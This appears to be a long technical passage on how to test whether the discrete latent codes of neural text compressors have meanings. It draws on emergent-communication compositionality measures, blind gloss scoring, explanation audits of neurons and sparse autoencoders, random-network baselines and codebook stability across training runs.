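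Emergent communication is the field that has worked on this question longest. It studies how neural networks develop a language of discrete symbols to solve a task together. In a typical experiment, networks play a version of Lewis's signalling game. The sender describes an object with a string of symbols, and the receiver uses the string to reconstruct the object or pick it out from a set of candidates. The researchers generate the objects, so they know every object's attributes and can compare them with the messages.

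### Measures of composition

Topographic similarity is the most common measure. It rests on the idea that objects with similar attributes should get similar messages. For every pair of objects, one computes the distance $d_X$ between the objects and the distance $d_M$ between their messages, then correlates the two lists:

$$\text{topsim}=\rho\big(d_X(x_i,x_j),\;d_M(m_i,m_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j .$$

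Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

The nine coloured shapes form 36 pairs. The Hamming distance counts the places in which two items differ, so the 18 pairs that share a colour or a shape are at distance 1, and the other 18 are at distance 2. In code A, the messages have the same distances as the objects, so the score is +1. Code B swaps distances 1 and 2 in all 36 pairs, so it scores −1, although both codes allow perfect reconstruction. For example, in code B the red circle (0 0) has no symbol in common with the red square (1 2), but it shares one with the green square (2 0), which differs from it in both colour and shape.

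The average score over all possible codes is 0, so code B's score of −1 doesn't mean that it is random. Code B would score +1 if the researcher had listed its two sums as the attributes, so topographic similarity depends on the attributes chosen beforehand.

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. It is high if each position in the message carries information about a single attribute:

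$$\text{posdis}=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)} .$$

Here $L$ is the message length, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $H(s_j)$ is its entropy. The symbol carries the most information about attribute $a_1^j$ and the second most about $a_2^j$. Each position in code A contributes $(1.58-0)/1.58=1$, so the score is 1. The score for code B is 0.

A variant for languages without fixed word order uses how often each symbol occurs in the message and ignores its position. Code A scores 0 on this variant because the symbol 0 means "red" in the first position and "circle" in the second. If the shapes had their own symbols, Code A would score 1. The variant suits Z-tokens better than the positional measure does, since no position in a Z-token sequence is reserved for a particular kind of fact.

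Both measures assume that a message just lists attributes. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed tree reconstruction error, which also covers nested structures such as a green square next to a blue triangle. The researcher supplies a derivation $d_i$ for each input $x_i$, stating how its parts fit together, and chooses a distance $\delta$ and a function that combines parts. An optimiser then finds one vector $\eta$ per basic part, such that the combined parts come as close as possible to the real messages $f(x_i)$:

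$$\eta^*=\arg\min_{\eta}\sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_\eta(d_i)\big),\qquad \text{TRE}=\frac1n\sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_{\eta^*}(d_i)\big).$$

$\hat f_\eta(d_i)$ is the message built from the parts, so an error of 0 means that the parts account for every message exactly. For the toy codes, we can write each symbol as three numbers, one 1 and two 0s, so that a message has six numbers. If we add the parts and measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences, code A has an error of 0. Code B has an error of 2, the same as predicting six zeros for every message, so knowing the colour and the shape separately does not help.

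This result depends on using ordinary addition. Code B also has an error of 0 if each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. For example, if green is 1 1 and a triangle is 2 1, their sum is 3 2, which becomes 0 2, the code for a green triangle. Andreas proves that if every input has its own derivation, some combining function always brings the error to zero, so the researcher has to restrict the kind of function in advance. Kharitonov and Baroni similarly point out that even highly opaque languages meet the usual definition of compositionality, in which the meaning of an expression is a function of its parts and the rules for combining them.

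The error also needs a chance baseline. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides it by the error for randomly assigned attributes. For real text, the derivations can come from parse trees, which *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses to divide phrases into parts. Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word English phrases and compared the errors with people's ratings of how much each phrase's meaning follows from its words. The correlation was moderate, at −0.34, and is negative because a low error means high compositionality. "Polo shirt" and "application form" had some of the lowest errors, while "nest egg" and "lip service" had some of the highest.

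### Languages that generalise without composition

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether success with new combinations implies composition. They trained pairs of small recurrent networks to describe objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They withheld a tenth of the combinations from training, so a pair might train on blue triangles and red circles but be tested on a blue circle.

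The networks were accurate on new combinations when the set of possible objects was large. With two attributes of 10 values each, test accuracy was zero, while with 100 values each, many pairs of networks were almost perfect. Accuracy depended on the variety of combinations as well as the amount of data. Given 10,000 objects drawn from attributes with 100, 140 and 200 values, accuracy on new objects was 92.7, 66.7 and 22.8 per cent respectively.

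Compositionality scores hardly predicted this success. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures in only 4 of 141 settings, and with a 1 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about four. This low count is limited evidence against a link, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation must reach nearly 0.8 to be significant. The spread of scores among successful languages is stronger evidence. In one setting, languages with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

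One of these languages used three symbols to describe two attributes. It reached over 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations and had a positional disentanglement score of 0.05. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in just one position across messages, the receiver got both attributes right in only 3 to 8 per cent of cases. Another language scored 0.70 and was closer to a human language. The receiver could name one attribute correctly 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other 68 per cent of the time from the second. The first symbol helped to resolve ambiguous cases.

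A high score for regularity predicts generalization better than generalization predicts a high score. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 per cent achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations. But on some measures, a language can score well without being useful for communication. Among 100 pairs of networks that Andreas trained, languages with low tree reconstruction error, which counts as a good score, tended to earn less reward. This was largely because many came from senders that used the same message for everything, which is perfectly regular but conveys no information.

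Almost every article a text compressor processes is a new combination of facts, so based on these experiments, we would expect it to decompress unseen articles accurately with or without composition. Training new receivers while keeping the sender fixed gave a more informative result. Positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how fast a new receiver of the original size learned the language, and at 0.80 with its accuracy on new combinations. A researcher could train one new decompressor on a fixed set of Z-token sequences, and another on the same sequences after a scrambling like code B's, which keeps all the information. If the first learned much faster, the original codes would have structure that a learner can use. This test doesn't need a list of attributes, but it wouldn't reveal what the structure is.

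### What the training objective guarantees

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, asked which training tasks lead to meaningful messages. They call a language semantically consistent if two inputs that get the same message are on average closer together than two random inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \,\big|\, S(x_1)=S(x_2)\big]\;<\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\big],$$

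where $S$ is the sender. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, and there are two messages. One sender groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. The receiver's best guesses are 0.5 and 10.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Another sender groups 0 with 11 and 1 with 10, so the best guess is 5.5 for both messages and the error is 25.25, the same as without any message. Training that penalises squared distance therefore favours the consistent sender.

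In a discrimination task, the receiver picks the right input out of a set of candidates. The receiver has to guess only when another candidate has the same message, which happens equally often with either sender, so both senders are optimal even though one groups the numbers senselessly. In general, the best achievable score depends only on how often each message occurs, so a sender that randomly assigns inputs to equally common messages can be optimal.

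The proof for reconstruction assumes that the receiver can compute any function, that the sender can use at least one consistent language, that training finds an optimum, and that distance between inputs reflects their meaning. Another theorem drops the first assumption and shows that neighbouring messages, such as those that differ in one symbol, also stand for similar inputs. It requires that the receiver's output change only slowly as the message changes, and that its largest error stay below a quarter of the average error of a constant guess.

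In experiments with images of simple shapes, reconstruction training reduced the variation among inputs with the same message by 48 per cent relative to a random baseline, and discrimination training reduced it by 18 per cent. Discrimination training can therefore produce some consistency, although the theory doesn't guarantee it. Topographic similarity was 0.34 after reconstruction training and 0.09 after discrimination training.

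Most text compressors don't meet the conditions of the theorem, even though their descriptions use the word "reconstruction". Li and colleagues train the decompressor to give the exact original text a high probability, and this loss ignores how similar other texts are to the original. Ben Zion and colleagues classify such training as a form of discrimination. In the example with four numbers, both senders leave the receiver with two equally likely candidates, so the loss is one bit for each. An optimal sender only has to convey as much information as possible, so any grouping by meaning would have to come from the networks' limits or their earlier training.

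Semantic consistency also holds trivially when every input gets its own message, because no two different inputs then share a message. With 8,000 codes and dozens or hundreds of positions, Z-token sequences come close to this case. Even a proof that whole sequences are consistent would therefore not show whether a single code, such as code 42, has a consistent meaning.

If we treat each code as a message and each encoder vector as an input, nearest-neighbour codebooks, such as the one Chang and colleagues use, fit the theorem better because their training penalises squared distance. But vectors that share a code need not be similar in meaning, and the argument doesn't cover how several codes combine.

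### Extracting a word list from a learned language

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, an algorithm that extracts a language's smallest meaningful units rather than giving the whole language a score. CSAR needs a collection of messages, each with a set of known meanings such as {red, square}. It lists every run of consecutive symbols and every subset of meanings, then calculates the mutual information between the presence of each run and the presence of each subset. It adds the best pair to a word list, removes that pair from every message where it occurs, and repeats the process on what is left.

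If the shapes in code A have their own symbols, each colour symbol occurs in exactly the three messages of its colour, so pairing the symbol with that colour gives 0.92 bits. The algorithm finds six entries, one for each colour and shape. In code B, the best pairs match whole messages to combinations of colour and shape, at 0.50 bits each, so the list has nine entries. With 31 colours and 31 shapes, the list would have 62 entries for code A and 961 for code B. The length of the list shows whether a language has separate symbols for colours and shapes or only a whole message for each combination.

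CSAR's word lists averaged 0.90 out of 1, with partial credit for near misses, on artificial languages whose true units were known. Two older methods from machine translation averaged about 0.72. CSAR did worse with small collections, overlapping multi-symbol units and units that express several meanings at once. On photo captions, it matched "cat" with cats and "skier" with a person and skis, but matches further down the list were looser, such as "sink" with a toothbrush.

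The networks' own languages were only partly like human languages. Units were between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long on average, so a dictionary with one entry per symbol would miss many of them. In a game about coloured shapes, "3 6" meant "not grey", "7 7" meant "not blue" and "4 5" meant "not yellow". These entries share no symbol for "not". The symbol 32 was an entry for circles, rectangles, triangles and ellipses, so it may just indicate that the message is about a shape.

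Running CSAR on a codebook of thousands of tokens would need much more data than the study used. The study's languages had at most 32 symbols, so 10,000 messages of up to ten symbols gave about 3,000 occurrences per symbol. A sentence of 25 text tokens becomes about five Z-tokens, so 3,000 occurrences of each of 8,000 codes would need roughly five million sentences. Fifty occurrences per code might be enough to find common and obvious meanings, but would still need 80,000 sentences.

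The inputs would have to be short, because the number of runs of consecutive codes grows quickly with length. Five codes contain 15 runs, while the 200 or so codes for a full window of text contain about 20,000. For their larger data sets, Boldt and Mortensen used shortcuts, such as keeping only the 500 or 1,000 most common symbols and ignoring runs of more than three. But if a compressor used its 8,000 codes evenly, the 500 most common would cover only 6 per cent of the text. The algorithm would also miss any fact that the compressor spreads over non-adjacent codes.

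Someone also has to supply the meanings. The simplest way is to generate sentences from templates, because the facts are then known, but the resulting word list may not hold for natural text. A plain set of meanings can't represent roles, since "A sued B" and "B sued A" both yield {A, B, sue}. Labels such as "plaintiff: A" would distinguish the two sentences, but the algorithm would treat "plaintiff: A" and "defendant: A" as unrelated meanings.

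### A test for text compressors

Template sentences also make it possible to test composition directly. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single fact.

| What changes | Example | What regular combination predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | "Acme sued Borland" / "Acme sued Corex" | Only the defendant's codes change, and in the same way with other plaintiffs |
| Roles | "Acme sued Borland" / "Borland sued Acme" | Largely the same codes in a different arrangement |
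| Negation | "The board approved the merger" / "The board did not approve the merger" | The same small change to the codes in sentences on other subjects |
| Scope of the negation | "Not all members voted" / "All members did not vote, they abstained" | The codes for "not" affect only the part they belong to |

The researcher first checks the decompressor's reconstructions, counting a pair as correct only if both sentences are right. A decompressor that ignores roles and always writes the more plausible version would get half of the sentences right but none of the pairs, and random guessing between the two versions would get a quarter of the pairs. Some pairs should include an implausible sentence, such as "the patient operated on the surgeon", because the decompressor is unlikely to guess it from general knowledge, just as it is unlikely to guess an Eiffel Tower in Lyon.

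Correct decoding shows that the sequence preserves a distinction, such as whether a sentence is negated, but an irregular encoding can preserve it too. To test for regularity, the researcher learns how negation changes the codes for some sentences and applies the same change to others. Suppose that negating 50 training sentences usually adds code 610 after the code for the verb. The researcher then adds 610 in that position for 200 new sentences and counts how many decode as the correct negation with everything else intact. As a baseline, the researcher repeats the test with a different code that is equally common. A language with separate units for "not grey" and "not blue" would fail this test even if every negated sentence decoded correctly.

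The hardest test is to join two code segments that never appear in the same sequence anywhere in the compressed training texts. With the toy codes, joining the first symbol of the red square to the second symbol of the green triangle should produce a red triangle. It does in code A, but in code B it produces the red square again. Splicing any two code B messages that differ in both colour and shape gives back one of the originals.

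Z-tokens have no marked boundaries, so the first test items should be pairs of short sentences, such as "The factory closed. The mayor resigned." The minimal pairs show which codes change with each sentence, and so where to cut. Later items can join a subject to a new predicate within one sentence. As with swaps of single codes, a failed splice isn't conclusive, because the compressor might never produce the joined sequence. The researcher should therefore also compress the target sentence normally and compare the two sequences. If the normal sequence decodes correctly but shares no codes with the splice, the compressor can express the new combination, but not by reusing the old parts.

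It isn't clear that anyone has run such a set of tests on a published text compressor. For Z-tokens, Li and colleagues suggest that some codes are relatively insensitive to word order, because two sentences about climate change, one active and one passive, share codes. They didn't include a control such as "Agricultural productivity threatens climate change", which keeps the words but reverses the roles. If its codes were the same, the compressor would have lost the roles as well as the word order. Shuffling the traces of Abstract Chain-of-Thought tested only sensitivity to order. The block replacement in CALR was closer to a recombination test, but it involved soft tokens rather than discrete ones.

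## Writing a dictionary of the tokens and testing it

Swapping and splicing codes can only confirm a meaning that someone has already written down. Researchers have written down few meanings for Z-tokens, and Li and colleagues report no test of their reading of codes 42 and 87 on other texts. A dictionary entry needs a definition that someone else can apply to new text and that could turn out to be wrong.

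### Writing a gloss and scoring it blind

To write a gloss for code 42, the researcher compresses a corpus and sets half of the documents aside. From the other half, the researcher draws 30 random occurrences of the code, each from a different document, and 30 passages where the compressor didn't use it. A person or a language model reads both sets and writes a gloss, such as "a date or period by which someone must act". The gloss should make clear whether borderline cases, such as expiry dates, count.

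To score the gloss for code 42, the researcher mixes passages with and without the code from the documents set aside. A reader who has the gloss but can't see the codes marks whether each passage matches it, and the researcher compares these marks with the compressor's output. The researcher then repeats the test with another code's gloss to get the chance baseline.

The score depends heavily on which passages without the code are used. Suppose code 42 occurs only next to deadlines in contracts, and contracts make up 2 per cent of the corpus. The gloss "contract language" fits every occurrence and hardly any random passage, so its accuracy is 99 per cent in a test with equal numbers of both. If the passages without the code all come from contracts, its accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The narrower gloss "deadlines in contracts" would pass both tests.

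Testing each code in a codebook of 8,000 on 100 passages takes 800,000 judgements, so researchers usually give this work to language models. They have mostly done this for neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation.

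*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied such scoring to 100 random neurons. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activated it most strongly, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new texts also activated it. Ten of them did, so guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini judged 86.6 per cent of the texts correctly for a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, and 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model of equal predictive quality. SAEBench, a common set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also reports the share of correct judgements, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

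These averages are more reliable than the individual scores behind them. If a description is right 87 per cent of the time, its score on 20 texts has a margin of error of about 15 points. Strong activations also make the task easier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture of random and top-activating ones, although the learned features still did better than the baselines.

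### Rare tokens and false alarms

A test with equal numbers of passages with and without a code hides how rare the code is. Let $\pi$ be the share of positions that have the code. Let $r$, the recall, be the share of those positions that the gloss fits, and let $f$, the false-alarm rate, be the share of all other positions that it also fits. Precision is the share of matching positions that really have the code:

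$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose a code occurs once in 1,000 positions, and its gloss has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of 100,000 positions, 100 have the code and 99,900 don't. The gloss fits 90 of the first group and 999 of the second, so only 90 of its 1,089 matches have the code, a precision of 8 per cent. In a test with equal numbers of positions with and without the code, the same gloss would have a precision of 99 per cent and be right 94.5 per cent of the time. If there were 8,000 equally common codes, each would occur once in 8,000 positions, and the precision would be 1 per cent.

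Whether this matters depends on how people use the dictionary. Someone who looks up code 42 needs to know how often its gloss is true where the code appears. This is the recall, and a recall of 90 per cent is very informative when the gloss fits only 1.1 per cent of positions overall. But an auditor who searches compressed contracts for code 42 to find every deadline would miss 92 per cent of them. Other codes may stand for the remaining deadlines, or the gloss may be too broad.

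Small tests can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If a gloss fits none of 50 passages without the code, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 per cent. For a code that occurs once in 8,000 positions, a precision of 50 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000, and confirming that would take about 27,000 passages with no false alarms. Collecting 100 passages that match the gloss and counting how many receive the code takes less work.

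### Testing explanations by prediction and by intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations from both directions. Earlier that year, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real values. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

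For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. The first test gave an average precision of 0.64, and the second an average recall of 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired explanations with random neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

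The explanations were therefore far better than chance, but anyone who used them as a dictionary would be misled about half the time. GPT-4's own scores gave no warning, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. (The sample contained only high scores, which makes a strong correlation less likely.)

Huang and colleagues describe how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". Even if one text in a hundred contained it, the chance that any of the five did would be about 5 per cent.

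In their second test, the researchers changed the neurons' values. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, setting it to the value it has for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons selected by their explanations. On most tasks, these neurons had no more influence on the answer than random ones. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words had much more influence, but it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

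For latent tokens, the single-token swap test is the equivalent of this intervention. Codes may do better than neurons because a code is the only entry at its position, while a neuron is one of thousands of numbers the model processes in parallel. Codebook Features showed that codes inside a model can have the effects researchers predict.

Huang and colleagues also criticise the language of the explanations. More than 30 per cent contained the phrase "related to", and such wording is vague. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. For a codebook, a workable compromise is to give each gloss a few examples that the code should cover and a few near misses that it shouldn't.

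### Readable features in untrained networks

Even a gloss that predicts a feature's new occurrences doesn't show that training gave the feature its meaning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the explanations to pick out correctly marked words in new text.

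In many settings, the explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector for each word in its input, so that a word no longer had a consistent embedding. The scores then fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed in larger models.

A random network can have readable features because it still processes the same word consistently. In a network with random weights but its original word embeddings, one feature responded to the word "small" in all the printed examples. Its explanation was simple but too broad, covering adjectives of size in general. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. Features of random networks tended to concentrate on one or a few words, while trained networks also had features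 that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations.

An explanation of the "small" feature can be accurate, but preserving a word's identity is a simple computation that even a random network performs. The high scores are therefore evidence that the explanations fit, but not that the network has learned a concept. The researchers don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

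Two studies from 2026 extend this result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each feature with a random direction and kept its cosine with that direction above 0.8 throughout training. Explanations of these restricted features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of causal edits, the restricted features scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. This test transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still naming French as its language.

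That is weaker evidence against interventions than it might seem, for two reasons. First, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36 per cent of its squared length from training, and features with completely fixed directions scored only about 0.6 on the edits. Second, the procedure learns which of more than 70,000 features to transfer, so it may find a combination that works even if no feature has a clear meaning. Swapping one latent token for another that the researcher has named in advance involves no such search.

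In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They trained sparse autoencoders several times from different random starting points and checked which features reappeared. A large share reappeared with a trained GPT-2, but most did not with a random one, although explanations of the random network's features could still score highly.

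### What carries over to codebooks

Latent tokens differ from sparse features in ways that change the tests.

| | Sparse feature | Latent token |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Varies, and scoring often favours the strongest activations | Occurs or doesn't, so a random sample of occurrences is enough |
| Number at one position | Typically dozens | One |
| Place in the text | A known word or word piece | Often none, because the code depends on the whole input |
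| Comparison between training runs | By direction, in the same hidden space | By use, because code numbers are arbitrary |

The same problems with rare occurrences and vague glosses apply here, as does the need for an untrained baseline. This baseline is easy to build for nearest-neighbour codebooks. The researcher passes text through an encoder with random weights, clusters its output vectors into the same number of codes, and has the same reader write and score glosses for them. Some of these codes will probably stand for common words.

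Such a code still belongs in a dictionary. If a compressor emits code 9 for the word "small" and the decompressor writes "small" in response, the entry is correct and useful, even if the system had to learn very little. The hypertokens in zip2zip also have exact expansions that no network learned. The baseline matters for the stronger claim that codes stand for concepts. A researcher can test that claim by replacing "small" with "little" in the source text and checking whether the compressor still emits code 9.

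### Why the nearest word is not a gloss

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a list of the words whose embeddings lie closest to a learned token's can look like a dictionary entry and still be completely misleading. Anyone can make such a list for Z-tokens and the reserved tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, because their embeddings are in the same space as those of ordinary words. For code 42, the list might be "deadline", "due" and "expiry".

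They worked with learned prompts, which are sequences of continuous vectors that make a frozen language model perform a task. To read such a prompt, researchers often replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to do a task well while staying close to a text that had nothing to do with it. If $p$ is the prompt, $E(t)$ the embeddings of the chosen text and $L$ its length, the training minimised

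$$\text{task loss}(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2}{L},$$

with $\gamma=0.01$ in the main experiments. They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, which were instructions for other tasks or random sentences.

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted prompt | Accuracy, prompt that reads as unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
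| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, a model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although the words nearest to the prompt formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts close to a correct description of their task did no better than prompts close to irrelevant text. Accuracy with both kinds was about 1.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, than with unrestricted prompts.

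This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose "film" has the embedding $(1,0)$ and "court" has $(0,1)$, and the nearest word is the one with the highest dot product, as in the experiments. Then "film" is the nearest word to both $(0.6,\,0.5)$ and $(9,\,-4)$. But the input is the vector, not its nearest word, so the model's layers can process the two vectors very differently.

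Khashabi and colleagues searched for misleading prompts, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces them. A single code can also vary in fewer ways than a long prompt. The team found it hard to keep a prompt close to a text of only four tokens without losing accuracy. In larger models, however, misleading prompts lost less accuracy.

Training does not reward a Z-token code for being near a word that describes it. The reserved tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought start from random embeddings, so a token's nearest word may just be left over from that random start. Nearest words are still an easy source of hypotheses, but one counts as a gloss only if it passes the same blind test as any other gloss and does better than the nearest words of other codes.

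### Does a retrained system learn the same tokens?

A codebook depends partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers. If a researcher retrains the compressor with another seed (the number that determines those random numbers), the code for deadlines may change from 42 to 5,107, which only requires renumbering the dictionary. A more serious problem is that the new codebook may have no code for deadlines.

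To compare two codebooks, the researcher compresses the same texts with both systems and counts how often each code from one coincides with each code from the other. This is simplest with fixed chunks, as in Token Assorted. Z-tokens have no definite place in the text, so the unit of comparison can be a short sentence instead. Here are invented counts for 100 chunks and two codebooks of three codes each.

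| | Code 1, second run | Code 2, second run | Code 3, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1, first run | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Code 2, first run | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| Code 3, first run | 4 | 3 | 18 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. It pairs code 1 with code 2, code 2 with code 1, and code 3 with code 3, and the codebooks then agree on 76 chunks. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the two runs were unrelated but used their codes equally often as before, the same pairs would coincide in 34 per cent of chunks. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

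$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}=\frac{0.76-0.34}{1-0.34}=0.64 .$$

With thousands of codes, the algorithm can also find matches in pure noise, so the researcher should choose the pairs on half of the texts and compute kappa on the rest. Kappa can still be misleadingly low if the second run splits the first run's code for deadlines into two, one for contracts and one for news stories. The mutual information between the codebooks, minus its value after shuffling, also captures matches that are split in this way.

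No one appears to have published this kind of comparison for Z-tokens or the reasoning codebooks, but results exist for sparse features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the hidden state. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each vector.

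Different training runs of an autoencoder with 32,768 features for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Overlap was lower in larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. After nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

A feature could have an accurate gloss without having a partner in the other run. One such feature had the gloss "Definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", which scored 0.91. The most similar feature in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had higher-scoring glosses.

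Gerasimov and colleagues found that features were more stable in GPT-2. Across 96 runs with 16,384 features each, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and roughly a tenth in at most 5 per cent. The higher figures may reflect the smaller autoencoder and the different model. The criterion was also looser, because it compared only the vectors that write features back. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were also active less often.

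Stability also depended on the type of autoencoder. A standard design that allows a fixed number of active features had 5 to 12 per cent unstable features, while an older one that only penalises activity had less than 1 per cent but reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. A codebook that selects exactly one code per position might be more or less stable, so its designers would have to measure this.

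### When two codebooks differ but both have meanings

Both codebooks can be meaningful even when kappa is low. French has separate words for a river that reaches the sea (*fleuve*) and one that flows into another river (*rivière*), while English usually uses "river" for both. A one-to-one matching would fail, although speakers of both languages know what their words mean. Two training runs might likewise divide the same subject matter differently.

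Gerasimov and colleagues have evidence for something similar. Their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of the hidden space in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 known features lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the plane but produced different directions within it, and these features reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove all unstable features in real models arise this way.

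If two codebooks differ, researchers should therefore compare what the codes can express rather than the codes themselves. They could train a translator from one code sequence to the other, but a successful translation wouldn't show that each symbol has a meaning. In the example of the coloured shapes, code A and code B translate into each other perfectly, but only code A has a meaning for each symbol.

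The list of translations also has to be short. Translating *fleuve* and *rivière* takes two entries, each of which holds in any sentence. Translating code B into colours and shapes takes a separate entry for every pair of symbols, so the list grows much faster than the number of colours and shapes. The researcher should count how many entries it takes to translate about 90 per cent of new text, and check whether the number levels off as the texts become more varied. Each codebook also needs its own glosses, which must pass the blind test and the swap test on the same set of texts. If both sets of glosses pass, the codebooks are two usable languages, but good translation between them doesn't make up for a failure by either one.

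Tokens can have meanings even if those meanings change when the compressor is retrained, but a dictionary of them is then less useful. If a hospital stored records as latent tokens and each retraining changed the codes, it would need a new dictionary every time. It would also have to keep each old dictionary for as long as it kept the records encoded with that version of the compressor.

### Other domains and other readers

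A dictionary written from encyclopedia articles should also work on contracts and novels. To test this, the researcher scores the same glosses on the new texts and compares recall and false-alarm rate, because precision also depends on how common the code is. Suppose a gloss has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If its code occurs once in 1,000 positions in contracts and once in 10,000 in novels, precision drops from 90 to 47 per cent, although the code means the same in both. If recall drops from 90 to 30 per cent, the code has another sense in novels, or no sense that the gloss captures.

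The glosses should also be tested with different readers. In several of these studies, the same language model writes the explanations and applies them, so it may rely on assumptions that the explanations don't state. Testing the glosses with a model from another developer, and with people on a random sample of perhaps 100 codes, would show whether the wording is sufficient. If the score falls from 85 to 60 per cent with a new reader, the glosses are too vague, even if the codes have clear meanings.

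The glosses may also depend on the decompressor. To test this, a researcher can freeze the compressor, train a new decompressor on a different base model, and repeat the swaps with the old glosses. If exchanging code 512 for code 97 turns Friday into Monday with both decompressors, the gloss describes how the compressor uses the codes, not just how one decompressor interprets them. If the new decompressor restores the texts equally well but the swaps no longer have the predicted effect, the sequences still carry the information, but the single codes have no meaning that both decompressors share.
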